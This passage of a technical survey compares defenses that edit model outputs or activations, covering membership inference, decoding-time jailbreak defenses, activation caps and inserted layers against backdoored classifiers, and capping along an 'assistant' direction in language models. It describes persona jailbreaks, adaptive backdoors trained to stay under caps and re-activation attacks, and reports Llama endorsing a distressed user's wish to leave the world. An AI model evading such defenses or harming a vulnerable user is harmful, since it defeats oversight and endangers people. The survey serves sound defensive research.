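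An output edit can also change labels, but it has little information about which ones are wrong. One defense adds random noise to the logits, which sometimes flips a close decision. The noise is as likely to push the decision toward the wrong class as toward the right one, and it lowered clean accuracy by 0.44 points in the ResNet-18 tests by Dashtbani and colleagues. A more selective rule would have to recognize which score lists came from attacked images, which is impossible when the scores are identical, as with the attacked cat and the second dog.

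### Hiding who was in the training data

Editing the outputs suits threats where an attacker extracts information from the model's scores. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained the model on its patients' records, finding someone's record in the training data reveals that they were a patient there. The attack works because models tend to give higher confidence scores to records they were trained on. *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) found that, on one dataset of purchases, average confidence was more than 25 percentage points higher for training records than for test records.

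Three defenses against this attack show how widely the cost of changing a short list of scores can vary:

- DynaNoise, from Forough and Haddadi (2025), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, adds random noise to the logits and adds more when the model is confident. It measures confidence as R = 1 − H/log k, where k is the number of classes and H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The variance of the noise is σ₀²(1 + λR), where the defender chooses σ₀ and λ. A final softmax step flattens the probabilities.
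- HAMP, the method in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, trains the model to be less confident, so it is only partly an output edit. When a query arrives, it also runs the model on a random input and gives the query that input's scores, rearranged to keep the original order of the classes.
- *MemGuard* (2019) searches for noise that turns the list of scores into an adversarial example against the attacker's own classifier. It then adds this noise with a certain probability, and repeats the search for every query.

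Forough and Haddadi compared all three. The accuracy and attack figures below are for CIFAR-10. The attack, LiRA, compares the model's error on a record with the errors of similar models trained with and without it. Guessing whether a record was in the training data would be right 50% of the time.

| Defense | Time per query | Clean accuracy | Correct membership guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 78.8% | 61.0% |
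| DynaNoise | 1.01× | 78.1% | 53.4% |
| HAMP | 2.0× | 74.2% | 50.0% |
| MemGuard | 198.8× | 78.8% | 58.9% |

MemGuard was the slowest defense and gave the least protection on this test. Its search took about 28 milliseconds per query, compared with 0.14 milliseconds for the undefended model, so the slowdown would be proportionally smaller for a larger model. Optimizing for every query can be faster. AAA's 100 steps added about 0.15 milliseconds in Chen and colleagues' tests, though on different hardware. HAMP's output step keeps the label, so its 4.5-point loss of accuracy must come from the change in training.

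DynaNoise offers the best trade-off here, but its protection is uneven. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it lowered LiRA's accuracy only from 57.2% to 56.0%. Forough and Haddadi also assume the attacker can't keep repeating a query, because averaging the answers would remove much of the noise. They don't claim protection against membership attacks that use only predicted labels.

### Changing a language model's next word

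A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A decoding-time defense changes the probabilities before each pick. Since each token affects the ones after it, changing an early token can change the whole reply, for example from a harmful answer to a refusal. By contrast, a label-preserving edit to a classifier's outputs can't correct the classifier's mistakes.

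The defender still needs a way to tell which tokens are safer. According to *TrajGuard* (2026), these defenses typically train an extra model on safety data, then use it to score candidate tokens and make refusals more likely. This model takes the conversation itself as input, so it can supply information missing from the original probabilities.

SafeDecoding is one such method. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the model to refuse harmful requests and runs it alongside the original for the first few tokens, where a reply usually commits to helping or refusing. If the original gives a token probability p and the copy gives it q, the token's new score is

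p + α(q − p).

Setting α above 1 exaggerates the difference between the two models. Suppose the original gives "Sure" a probability of 50% and "Sorry" 30%, while the copy gives each 40%. With α at 3, "Sure" falls to 20% and "Sorry" rises to 60%.

The defender has to train the copy in advance and keep it in memory. The extra computation per query is small if the reply is long. If the copy runs for the first two tokens of a 200-token reply, the number of model runs rises from 200 to 202, although the copy also has to read the prompt. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) notes that most decoding-time defenses need fine-tuning and at least one run of the large model per token, and aims for a lighter method.

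*Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) compared SafeDecoding with 13 other defenses on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The results below appear to come from XSTest, a benchmark of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. Paraphrase rewrites the prompt, Erase-and-Check tests shortened versions of it for harmful content, and Prompt Guard is a separate classifier that screens prompts.

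| Defense | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Handled correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 8.0% | 94.4% |
| SafeDecoding | 4.5% | 6.4% | 94.2% |
| Paraphrase | 6.5% | 33.2% | 78.4% |
| Erase-and-Check | 0% | 46.8% | 74.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 100% | 44.4% |

SafeDecoding preserved the model's usefulness on benign prompts far better than the three defenses that act on the prompt. It didn't make the model safer on this test, but the undefended model already refused nearly all the harmful prompts, leaving little room for improvement. SafeDecoding and no defense differ by about four prompts in each of the first two columns, too few to show a real change in either direction.

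## Capping unusually large activations

For a backdoor to work, the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the image. A stop sign with a small sticker on it still has the shape, color and lettering of a stop sign, yet the backdoored network has to classify it as something else. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, argue that triggers do this by producing unusually large activations. Training overfits to the trigger because the attacker puts the same pattern in every poisoned training image, while real members of a class vary in angle, lighting and detail.

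They illustrate the effect with a linear model, in which each class score is a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose the trained model classifies every training image with a margin of at least τ. It then scores "stop" at least τ above "speed limit" on a clean stop sign, and at least τ below it on the same sign with the trigger. The trigger alone must therefore shift the difference between the two scores by at least 2τ. Deep networks aren't linear, but Wang and colleagues observed a similar effect in them, with some neurons in each layer having abnormally large activations.

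### How a cap works

An activation cap is a fixed edit that replaces each activation a with

min(a, z),

where z is the highest value the defender allows. Most image classifiers use ReLU, a function that turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so their activations have a floor but no ceiling. In a convolutional layer, every position in a channel shares one cap.

Suppose a network gives a stop sign a "stop" score of 12 and computes the sign's "speed limit" score by summing ten channels. None of these channels exceeds 2 on clean images, so the defender caps each one at 2. One trigger adds 8 to a single channel, and another adds 0.8 to each of the ten.

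| Image | The ten channels | "Speed limit" score, no caps | "Speed limit" score, caps at 2 | Answer with caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | all at 1 | 10 | 10 | stop |
| Concentrated trigger | one at 9, nine at 1 | 18 | 11 | stop |
| Spread-out trigger | all at 1.8 | 18 | 18 | speed limit |

The caps leave the clean image unchanged and remove 7 of the 8 points that the concentrated trigger adds. The spread-out trigger also adds 8 points but stays under every cap. Lowering the caps to 1.1 would block it, but would also reduce the scores of real speed-limit signs. If a sign had all ten channels at 1.8 and a "stop" score of 13, its speed-limit score would fall from 18 to 11, and the network would classify it as a stop sign.

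### Fitting the caps to clean images

The defender wants the caps to be as low as possible without changing the network's answers on clean images. The original method, Maximum-Margin Backdoor Mitigation (MM-BM), starts with high caps and uses gradient descent to minimize

average of (capped logit − original logit)² + λ × (total size of the caps).

The average covers every class score on every clean image. The total size is the sum of the lengths of the cap vectors, one for each capped layer. The program raises λ when the capped network classifies at least 95% of the clean images correctly and lowers it otherwise. Matching the original logits instead of the labels also helps avoid overfitting.

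For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues capped activations in the first, fifth and ninth convolutional layers of a ResNet-18. These layers normally have 64, 64 and 128 channels, so the defender sets 256 caps. Fitting them took about 25 seconds, compared with 34 to 43 seconds for three defenses that fine-tune the weights. The caps add almost no computation to a query. In a layer with 3×3 filters and 64 input channels, computing one activation takes 576 multiplications, and capping it takes one comparison.

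The MM-BM experiments used ten groups of ten poisoned CIFAR-10 classifiers. Eight groups had small local triggers, such as one altered pixel or a 3×3 patch. Before the defense, these attacks succeeded 91% to 99.9% of the time, and clean accuracy was between 91% and 92%. With 20 clean images per class, MM-BM cut average attack success to between 1.8% and 12.2%, with clean accuracy between 87.2% and 90.8%. With 500 images per class, attack success was at most 2.4% and clean accuracy was about 90%. Fine-pruning with 500 images per class usually kept slightly more accuracy, but left attack success above 60% in all eight groups.

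The other two groups had a chessboard trigger, which brightens every other pixel by 3 steps out of 255. The attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time with 20 images per class, and 53% to 55% of the time with 500. This trigger raised internal activations only slightly above their clean levels. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network learns to respond to such a faint pattern through moderate changes in many neurons, as with the spread-out trigger in the example. On a dataset of German traffic signs, the chessboard attack still succeeded 78.2% of the time.

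Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* that the penalty on the caps isn't adjusted for the network's size or the typical activation level in each layer, so a suitable λ may differ between architectures. They also note that the original tests don't show how often the capped network classifies triggered images correctly.

### Limiting the margin instead

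The successor method, Maximum-Margin Activation Clipping (MMAC), keeps the first term of the objective and changes the penalty. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, minimize

average of (capped logit − original logit)² + λ × (average largest margin for each class).

To find the largest margins, the program starts from random images and alters them until the network scores one class as far above all the others as possible. It then adjusts the caps to reduce those margins, searches for new images and repeats. The defender doesn't need a real trigger or a guess at what one looks like.

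MM-BM penalizes a high cap even if the channel has little influence on the answer, while MMAC penalizes the combined effect the channels can have. In the stop-sign example, an artificial image could push all ten channels to 2 and give "speed limit" a score of 20, so MMAC's penalty would favor lowering caps that look harmless individually. This is probably why MMAC does better against the chessboard trigger. However, its repeated search raises the fitting time from about 25 seconds to 274.

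### Comparing the capped and uncapped networks

A defender can also keep both versions of the network and use the difference between them to detect triggers. This extension of MMAC is called the Maximum-Margin Defense Framework (MMDF). It runs each image through the original network, takes the predicted class and computes

S = (margin of that class without caps) − (margin of that class with caps).

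In the example, the concentrated trigger gives "speed limit" a margin of 6 without caps and −1 with them, so S is 7. On the clean stop sign, the caps change nothing, so S is 0. The defender measures S on the clean images, fits a bell curve to the results and flags any new image whose S would occur less than 0.5% of the time. The defender keeps the original network's answer for unflagged images. For flagged images, the defender either gives no answer or uses the capped network's highest-scoring class other than the one the original network chose.

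Each query now needs two passes, which roughly doubles the computation. The passes can run in parallel, so the delay doesn't have to double, and both networks can share one copy of the weights.

Wang and colleagues compared the three methods on CIFAR-10 with 50 clean images per class. The table gives attack success followed by the share of triggered images classified correctly, both in percent. WaNet warps the image slightly, the input-aware attack generates a different trigger for each image, and the clean-label attack poisons training images but keeps their correct labels.

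| Attack | No defense | MM-BM | MMAC | MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 99.3 / 0.6 | 81.8 / 14.2 | 26.2 / 52.1 | 0.5 / 67.4 |
| Patch | 99.4 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 86.5 | 2.2 / 83.6 | 0.1 / 86.0 |
| Blended patch | 95.1 / 4.7 | 3.5 / 86.9 | 4.0 / 85.2 | 1.2 / 86.9 |
| WaNet | 96.3 / 3.5 | 9.9 / 78.2 | 4.2 / 84.2 | 2.7 / 85.0 |
| Input-aware | 94.3 / 5.5 | 1.6 / 79.8 | 1.7 / 81.9 | 3.4 / 80.8 |
| Clean-label | 94.1 / 5.7 | 1.8 / 85.8 | 1.7 / 85.8 | 0.0 / 86.8 |

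These results partly answer the criticism by Dunnett and colleagues, because the caps usually restore the correct label as well as blocking the attacker's. MMAC clearly improves on MM-BM against the chessboard and WaNet attacks, but the two are about equal against the others. MMAC's average of 26.2% for the chessboard attack has a standard deviation of 36 points, so it worked well on some models and badly on others. With MMDF, the network almost never gave the attacker's label, but it still mislabeled about a third of chessboard images.

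The defenses also reduce accuracy on models with no backdoor, from 91.4% to 88.7% with MM-BM, 87.5% with MMAC and 89.0% with MMDF. MMDF can change the answer only on images it flags, and it does so by excluding the original network's answer, which guarantees a mistake if that answer was right. Its loss of 2.4 points therefore means it flagged at least 2.4% of clean images, almost five times the intended 0.5%.

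### Attacks that keep activations small

An attacker who controls training can try to build a backdoor that stays under the caps. Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the defense and had the defender's clean images. This attacker fitted caps to the current model, trained it further while penalizing any activation that exceeded its cap when the trigger was present, then repeated both steps. The trigger was a small patch.

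| Penalty weight | Clean accuracy, no defense | Attack success, MMAC | Attack success, MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90.0% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 88.7% | 15.8% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 82.3% | 39.4% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 77.8% | 53.1% | 2.3% |

Wang and colleagues argue that the attack isn't practical because it lowers clean accuracy so much that a buyer would become suspicious. This argument is convincing for the last two rows but less so for the second. A buyer with no other model for comparison might easily accept the second row's 88.7% accuracy, and the attack succeeds about six times as often there as in the first row. MMDF holds up much better, although the attacker's penalty applies to individual activations and not to S, the quantity that MMDF measures. The attack also used a patch, which the caps handle well. A stronger test would start with a chessboard trigger, which partly evades the caps even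 when the attacker isn't trying to evade them.

The original MM-BM tests included a different adaptive attack, which reduced the attacker's target-class margin to hide the backdoor from a separate detector. The attack evaded the detector, but MM-BM still cut its average success rate to 2.3%, with 85.8% clean accuracy. The attack wasn't designed to keep activations below the caps, so it is a weaker test of them.

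Newer backdoors differ widely in how much they change a network's activations. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the largest average change that a trigger causes in any channel of the last convolutional layer. On CIFAR-10, it was 413 for DFBA, which concentrates the backdoor in one channel per layer, and 3.9 for an ordinary patch attack. It was 2.4 for Grond, an attack from *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) designed to leave few traces in the weights, although Grond succeeded 92.9% of the time. Caps therefore seem more likely to stop DFBA than Grond, but the outcome also depends on how high the caps are set.

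### Capping models that have no backdoor

Networks can also become overconfident without an attacker. If the training set has 100 times as many cars as frogs, the network may tend to choose "car" whenever an image is unclear. *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2023) describes a method called MMOM, which corrects this by capping activations.

MMAC preserves the original logits on clean images, but here those logits are the problem, so the objective has to change. MMOM keeps the margin penalty but replaces the first term with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which rewards a high probability for the correct label. The defender needs a small labeled set with the same number of images from each class. These tests used 50 images per class for CIFAR-10 and 5 for CIFAR-100.

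For a network trained on a version of CIFAR-10 whose class sizes declined gradually, with the most common class 100 times as large as the rarest, MMOM raised test accuracy from 73.4% to 81.0%. GCL reached 82.5%, but it corrects the imbalance during training, so the defender must control training to use it. MMAC's objective lowered accuracy slightly, to 72.6%. Training the same network for 1,000 passes instead of 200 made it less accurate on the two rarest classes, and MMOM then raised overall accuracy from 75.1% to 82.8%.

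The margin penalty contributed little to these gains. MMOM reached 80.1% on CIFAR-10 without the penalty and at most 80.8% with it, across the penalty weights tested. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from fitting the caps to balanced, labeled images.

Capping activations can't add knowledge that the network never learned. In one CIFAR-100 test, half of the classes had only five training images each, and the network misclassified almost all of their test images. MMOM lowered overall accuracy from 39.2% to 37.1% because the caps reduced accuracy on the common classes without improving it on the rare ones. On models trained normally with balanced data, it lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. A defender who doesn't know whether a model is poisoned or just badly trained has to choose between the two objectives, and Wang and colleagues suggest running both in parallel.

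### Capping along an "assistant" direction

In language models, a cap can limit how far the features move in one chosen direction, instead of limiting every channel. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use this approach against jailbreaks that rely on role-play. To find the direction, they had models answer questions normally and in the roles of up to 275 characters, such as a pirate or a ghost. They then subtracted the average features of the role-played answers from those of the normal answers, and called the result the Assistant Axis.

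For a feature vector h and an axis v of length 1, the projection ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies toward the assistant end. The edit is

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Despite the name "activation capping", this edit sets a floor on the projection. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the edit adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, nothing changes. A steering vector would shift both projections by the same amount.

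The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of projections from normal and role-played answers. This is close to the average for normal assistant answers, so the edit probably changes some ordinary replies. Editing a single layer had little useful effect. After trying different thresholds and ranges of layers, they chose layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The defense consists of one threshold per layer, 8 for Qwen and 16 for Llama, plus the directions computed from averages.

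Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 persona-based jailbreak prompts. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time across the three models tested, so a 60% cut would still leave 26% to 35%. Capping caused no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings improved scores slightly. However, the researchers used these jailbreak and benchmark scores to choose the setting, so the trade-off may look somewhat better than it would on new prompts.

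They also replayed conversations in which a model had drifted away from its usual persona. In one, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognized the messages as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. These cases are encouraging. However, the jailbreak prompts came from an existing dataset, so the study doesn't show how well capping would work against an attacker who knows about it. Distance from the assistant persona is also an imperfect measure of harm. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from it, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

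The thresholds also depend on the language of the conversation. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) compared Qwen3-32B's normal answers in 31 languages with thresholds calibrated on English. Only the English average was above the threshold. The cap would therefore alter typical answers in the other 30 languages, and would generally move them furthest in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues did not generate capped answers, so the effect on quality and safety is still unknown. They suggest calibrating each language separately, which would require 248 thresholds instead of 8 for 31 languages and eight layers.

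## Inserting one small trained layer

A cap treats each channel separately, so it can miss a trigger that raises many channels slightly. *Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense that works on combinations of channels. The defender inserts one new layer into the backdoored network and trains only that layer. The method, neural polarizer-based defense (NPD), is named after optical polarizers, which let through light waves with some orientations and block others.

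### Mixing channels to cancel a trigger

The inserted layer is a 1×1 convolution followed by batch normalization. At each position in the image, the convolution computes every new channel as a weighted sum of all the old ones. Batch normalization then rescales and shifts each channel. Once training is over, the layer turns the feature vector h at each position into

a × (W h) + b,

where W is the matrix of convolution weights, and a and b hold one scale and one shift for each channel. Training starts with the layer passing every feature through unchanged, so the network initially behaves as it did before.

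Suppose one channel responds to both speed-limit signs and the trigger, and a second responds only to the trigger. A real speed-limit sign has the values (5, 0). A stop sign with the trigger has (6, 5), because the trigger adds 5 to each channel. A pruning mask has to keep or remove the whole first channel, and a cap at 5 only lowers the triggered stop sign's first value from 6 to 5. The polarizer can replace the first channel with the first minus the second, which gives 5 for the real speed-limit sign and 1 for the triggered stop sign.

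### Training on imitation triggers

If the defender knew the trigger and the attacker's target class, training would be simple. Let x be a clean image, x_Δ the same image with the trigger, y the correct class, T the target class and s_k the probability that the defended network gives to class k. NPD combines three losses:

- The clean loss, −log s_y(x), keeps the network accurate on ordinary images.
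- The target loss, −log(1 − s_T(x_Δ)), makes the attacker's class less likely on triggered images.
- The recovery loss, −log s_y(x_Δ) − log(1 − max s_k(x_Δ)), where the maximum covers the wrong classes, makes the correct class more likely and the strongest wrong class less likely.

On CIFAR-10, the three losses have weights of 1, 0.4 and 0.4. If the network assigns a triggered image a 90% probability of being in the target class and an 8% probability of being in the correct one, the target loss is 2.30 and the recovery loss is 4.83. If training changes those probabilities to 5% and 90%, the target loss falls to 0.05 and the recovery loss to 0.16.

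The defender doesn't know the trigger or the target class, so NPD has to imitate them. This makes training a two-level optimization, in which an inner search finds a stand-in for the trigger and an outer step trains the layer to undo it. For each batch of clean images, the program:

1. Takes the most likely wrong class for each image, y′, as a guess at the attacker's target.
2. Searches for a small change δ that pushes the image toward that class. It takes five gradient steps and keeps the total size of the change, measured as a Euclidean length, at or below 3.
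3. Treats x + δ as the triggered image and updates the new layer once to reduce the three losses.

It then repeats the search on the next batch, against the updated layer. With 2,500 clean images, batches of 128 and 50 passes over the data, the layer gets about 1,000 updates.

Zhu and colleagues also trained the layer with some of the losses removed. The clean loss alone cut the success rate of BadNets, which adds a small white patch, to 1.2%, but left that of Blended, which faintly overlays a cartoon on the whole image, at 99.6%. Adding the target loss only lowered Blended's success rate to 98.3%, while using all three losses lowered it to 0.4%. For some attacks, the network therefore has to learn to recover the correct answer as well as to make the guessed class less likely.

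### When the guessed class is wrong

The inner search approximates the trigger well only if it pushes images toward the attacker's real target. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the Trojan attack, whose trigger is a pattern optimized to fool the network. They trained the layer on changes aimed at the real target, at a wrong class, at random classes or at no particular class. Aiming at the real target steadily removed the backdoor with little effect on accuracy. Aiming at the wrong class failed to remove it, and with the other two methods the attack success rate rose and fell during training.

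A likely explanation is that different classes depend on different combinations of channels, so training the layer to block false evidence for "truck" may not block a trigger's false evidence for "airplane". Each update can also change which wrong class is most likely, so NPD may switch targets before fully removing the backdoor.

In the 2023 experiments, NPD reduced attack success to an average of 1.6% across eight CIFAR-10 attacks, with clean accuracy at 90.7%. A version that knew the target class instead of guessing it averaged 1.2% attack success and 92.1% accuracy. Knowing the class therefore improved accuracy more than protection, and it made the defense worse against the image-warping attack WaNet.

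### Using the backdoored network's own answer

When an attack succeeds, the backdoored network predicts the attacker's target class. The class-conditional version, CNPD, uses this prediction instead of guessing the target. It first runs the image through the original network and records the predicted class. It then sends the features through an inserted layer that also receives this class, and returns the resulting prediction.

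If the original network predicts "speed limit", the inserted layer has to judge whether the evidence for a speed limit is genuine. Training prepares it by pushing clean images toward every class in turn or at random, so the defender no longer needs to know which class the attacker chose. Zhu and colleagues built three variants:

- The replicated version has a separate NPD layer for each class.
- The embedding version represents each class as a small grid of numbers and adds the grid to the features as an extra channel. Two convolutions, with a ReLU between them, then process the features.
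- The attention version has a larger set of numbers for each class and uses it to calculate how much each channel should draw on the others. A final convolution produces the filtered features.

The table compares the variants on a ResNet-18. The counts of free values come from the layer shapes, assuming 512 channels throughout the inserted parts. The extra computation is estimated from the number of multiplications, assuming the second pass reuses all the features before the insertion point.

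| Defense | Free values, 10 classes | Free values, 200 classes | Fitting time, 200 classes | Extra computation per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPD | 0.26 million | 0.26 million | 7.2 minutes | 0.8% |
| CNPD, replicated | 2.6 million | 53 million | 504 minutes | 8% |
| CNPD, embedding | 0.53 million | 0.54 million | 7.5 minutes | 8% |
| CNPD, attention | 0.55 million | 1.3 million | 8.5 minutes | 9% |

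Running the whole network twice would roughly double the computation. Because the new layer sits just before the last convolution, the second pass can reuse the features computed before it and adds little computation. NPD needs only one pass, and a defender can sometimes merge its linear layer into the next one to remove even the 0.8% overhead.

With 200 classes, the replicated version has almost five times as many free values as the network it protects, so it is hardly a small edit. The other versions are quick to fit, but training one layer saves less time than one would expect from the number of free values. In the 2023 tests on CIFAR-10, NPD took 55 seconds, while I-BAU, which trains the whole network, took 57. NPD made ten times as many passes over the data in that time, but every inner search still had to compute gradients through the whole network. On the 200-class dataset, two weight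 edits, a pruning method and NAD (which retrains the network with a fine-tuned copy as its teacher), took only about 5 minutes.

Since CNPD produces answers with and without the new layer, the defender can also compare them and flag an image if they differ. On CIFAR-10, this comparison detected 99.7% of triggered images on average across eight attacks, while four existing detectors averaged between 22% and 80%. It also flagged 5.5% of clean images. If one query in 1,000 carried a trigger, the defender would get about 55 false alarms for each triggered image detected.

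### Comparison with pruning and fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues compared their methods with nine weight-editing defenses on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. The attackers poisoned 10% of the training images. The table gives average clean accuracy followed by average attack success, both in percent, for ResNet-18 classifiers. The averages cover ten attacks, except in the CIFAR-10 column, which omits Adap-Blend, an attack designed to make poisoned features harder to tell from clean ones.

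| Defense | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0 / 95.7 | 97.5 / 96.1 | 56.2 / 90.2 |
| Fine-Pruning | 92.5 / 13.9 | 98.3 / 34.1 | 48.8 / 19.6 |
| FT-SAM | 92.5 / 2.6 | 97.5 / 2.5 | 52.0 / 22.2 |
| SAU | 88.9 / 2.9 | 96.7 / 3.4 | 52.9 / 5.4 |
| NPD | 90.8 / 1.7 | 96.9 / 3.9 | 50.3 / 2.5 |
| CNPD, attention | 91.9 / 0.5 | 97.7 / 0.2 | 52.8 / 0.2 |

The attention version had the lowest attack success on all three datasets. It also held seven CIFAR-10 attacks on a different network, VGG19, to success rates below 1.5% each. The original NPD did less well, and on the traffic signs FT-SAM had both higher accuracy and lower attack success.

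FT-SAM was also competitive with the attention version on CIFAR-10, where it kept about half a percentage point more accuracy. It was better on both measures against WaNet and against a patch attack that gives each class a different target. Fine-Pruning did even better against WaNet, reducing attack success to 0.7% with no loss of accuracy.

CNPD's advantage is clearest on Tiny ImageNet, but FT-SAM's average there is misleading because three attacks still succeeded between 45% and 90% of the time, while the other seven succeeded at most 2.1% of the time. Some weight edits also kept more accuracy against particular attacks. After the WaNet attack, the pruning method ANP left 57.3% accuracy and 0.4% attack success, compared with 52.8% and 0.02% for the attention version. A defender might reasonably prefer ANP's result, but couldn't know in advance that the attack was WaNet, and against Blended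 on the same dataset, ANP left attack success at 43.8%.

These experiments followed BackdoorBench's settings, which leave WaNet models undertrained. This may explain some of the weight edits' success against WaNet, since fine-tuning can finish the training, while a polarizer leaves the original weights unchanged.

NPD's results also varied with how much of the training data the attacker had poisoned. In the 2023 tests, the Blended attack succeeded after the defense 11.1% of the time at 5% poisoning, 0.4% at the standard 10%, and 24.9% at 40%. An average at one poisoning rate may therefore make the defense look more reliable than it is.

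### Fewer clean images

A defender often has far fewer than 2,500 clean images. Zhu and colleagues repeated their tests on three CIFAR-10 attacks with smaller clean sets and compared NPD with I-BAU and ANP. The table gives average clean accuracy followed by average attack success, in percent. The undefended models averaged 92.6% accuracy.

| Clean images | I-BAU | ANP | NPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 77.8 / 14.9 | 92.1 / 27.0 | 89.4 / 0.9 |
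| 250 | 71.0 / 51.1 | 91.7 / 15.9 | 89.3 / 3.6 |
| 50 | 67.4 / 73.3 | 88.0 / 14.2 | 88.2 / 6.7 |

With 50 images, or five per class, I-BAU badly damaged the network and failed to stop the attacks, while NPD lowered accuracy by about 4 points. CNPD gave similar results across seven attacks. With 50 images, the attention version had 88.9% accuracy and 3.5% attack success, while the embedding version had 86.1% accuracy and 1.2% attack success.

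These results support training one layer instead of the whole network, but as with the invertible masks, the number of free values doesn't fully explain them. With 50 images, NPD has more than 5,000 free values per image. ANP learns only a mask over the neurons, yet its accuracy fell by about as much. NPD may do well partly because its layer starts out changing nothing and works on features the network has already learned.

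The 2023 comparison also leaves out FT-SAM, the strongest fine-tuning method in the main CIFAR-10 results, so it doesn't show whether NPD beats the best weight edits when clean images are scarce.

Individual results were also noisy. With the attention version, the Trojan attack succeeded 20.7% of the time when the defender had 250 clean images but 2.0% of the time with 50. More data is unlikely to have made the defense worse, so the difference probably comes from variation between training runs.

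### Why deeper positions work better

Zhu and colleagues tried placing NPD after each convolution in a ResNet-18, and the 2025 study repeated the test with CNPD's attention version. In both tests, placing the layer early in the network lowered accuracy and gave weaker protection.

One reason is that later layers can magnify a small error. If each layer enlarged an error by 20%, an error introduced ten layers before the output would grow about sixfold, while one introduced two layers before it would grow by 44%. Real networks don't magnify errors this evenly, but an error from a shallow edit passes through more layers that could magnify it.

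The other reason is that trigger and benign features are easier to separate deeper in the network. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and colors, which a sticker shares with the sign underneath. A linear layer there can't easily remove the sticker's edges without removing some of the sign's. Deeper layers combine these patterns into evidence for particular classes.

The placement test is also evidence against judging a defense by the number of weights it has to search over. A ResNet-18 has only 64 channels in its first stage, so a polarizer there needs 4,096 convolution weights instead of 262,144. The smaller search gave worse results because a good solution at that depth was harder to find or didn't exist.

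### The bound on backdoor risk

Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound on how often a backdoor can succeed against CNPD. They define the backdoor risk as the share of images from other classes that the defended network assigns to the target class once the attacker adds the trigger. The CNPD risk is the share of those images for which some change of size ρ or less makes the defended network predict that same class. The theorem states that

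backdoor risk ≤ CNPD risk.

The result assumes that the backdoor in the original network works on every image and that the trigger changes each image by no more than ρ. A trigger this small is one of the changes that the CNPD risk already covers, so it can't succeed more often than the worst of those changes.

Both assumptions can fail in practice. Adap-Blend succeeded on only 74% of images in the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. The experiments used ρ = 3 on CIFAR-10, and a simple trigger can be larger than that. If color values run from 0 to 1, a white 3×3 patch on a black background changes 27 values by 1 each, so its length is √27, or about 5.2. CNPD still worked well against the patch, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

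The bound also depends on the worst possible change, which the defender usually can't find. Five gradient steps may miss it, so a low measured risk doesn't guarantee a low true risk. The bound would also hold for a fine-tuned network, because the proof doesn't depend on the inserted layer.

According to a second theorem, each class has a linear filter, in the form of a projection, that makes the classifier's prediction uncorrelated with whether the image is poisoned. The theorem applies to a simplified classifier trained with squared error, and assumes that different images always have different features, so the trigger can't completely overwrite an image. Constructing the projection requires knowing which images are poisoned, so the theorem doesn't show that a defender with only clean images can find it.

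### Independent tests and adaptive attacks

There is little independent evidence about the polarizer. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) included NPD among the 27 defenses they implemented in *BackdoorBench*, but several of them also developed NPD. NPD was not among the 16 defenses that Abad and colleagues ran under common conditions, nor among the 17 tested against the Grond attack in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*.

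Tests by Abad and colleagues give reason for caution about larger datasets. On ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and more than a million images, I-BAU and NAD severely reduced clean accuracy. The only defense that stopped the attacks and kept accuracy high filters the data before training. The largest dataset in the polarizer experiments, Tiny ImageNet, has 100,000 training images of 64×64 pixels.

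None of the attacks in the polarizer comparisons was designed to defeat an inserted layer. Adap-Blend comes closest, since it makes clean and poisoned features harder to separate. The attention version of the polarizer reduced Adap-Blend's success rate to 0% on both the traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, but the attacker in Adap-Blend doesn't know about the polarizer or adjust the trigger to get past it.

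Attackers can make such adjustments after a defender has repaired a model. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024), which shares authors with the polarizer papers, tested this on models repaired by weight edits. The attacker searches for a small change to the triggered image that makes the backdoor work again. With full access to the model, this generally restored attack success to near its original level, although it was less effective against SAU and a method called FST. Dunnett and colleagues tested a version that needs only the model's scores and unlimited queries. Their own invertible masks kept attack success below 50% in only half of the cases.

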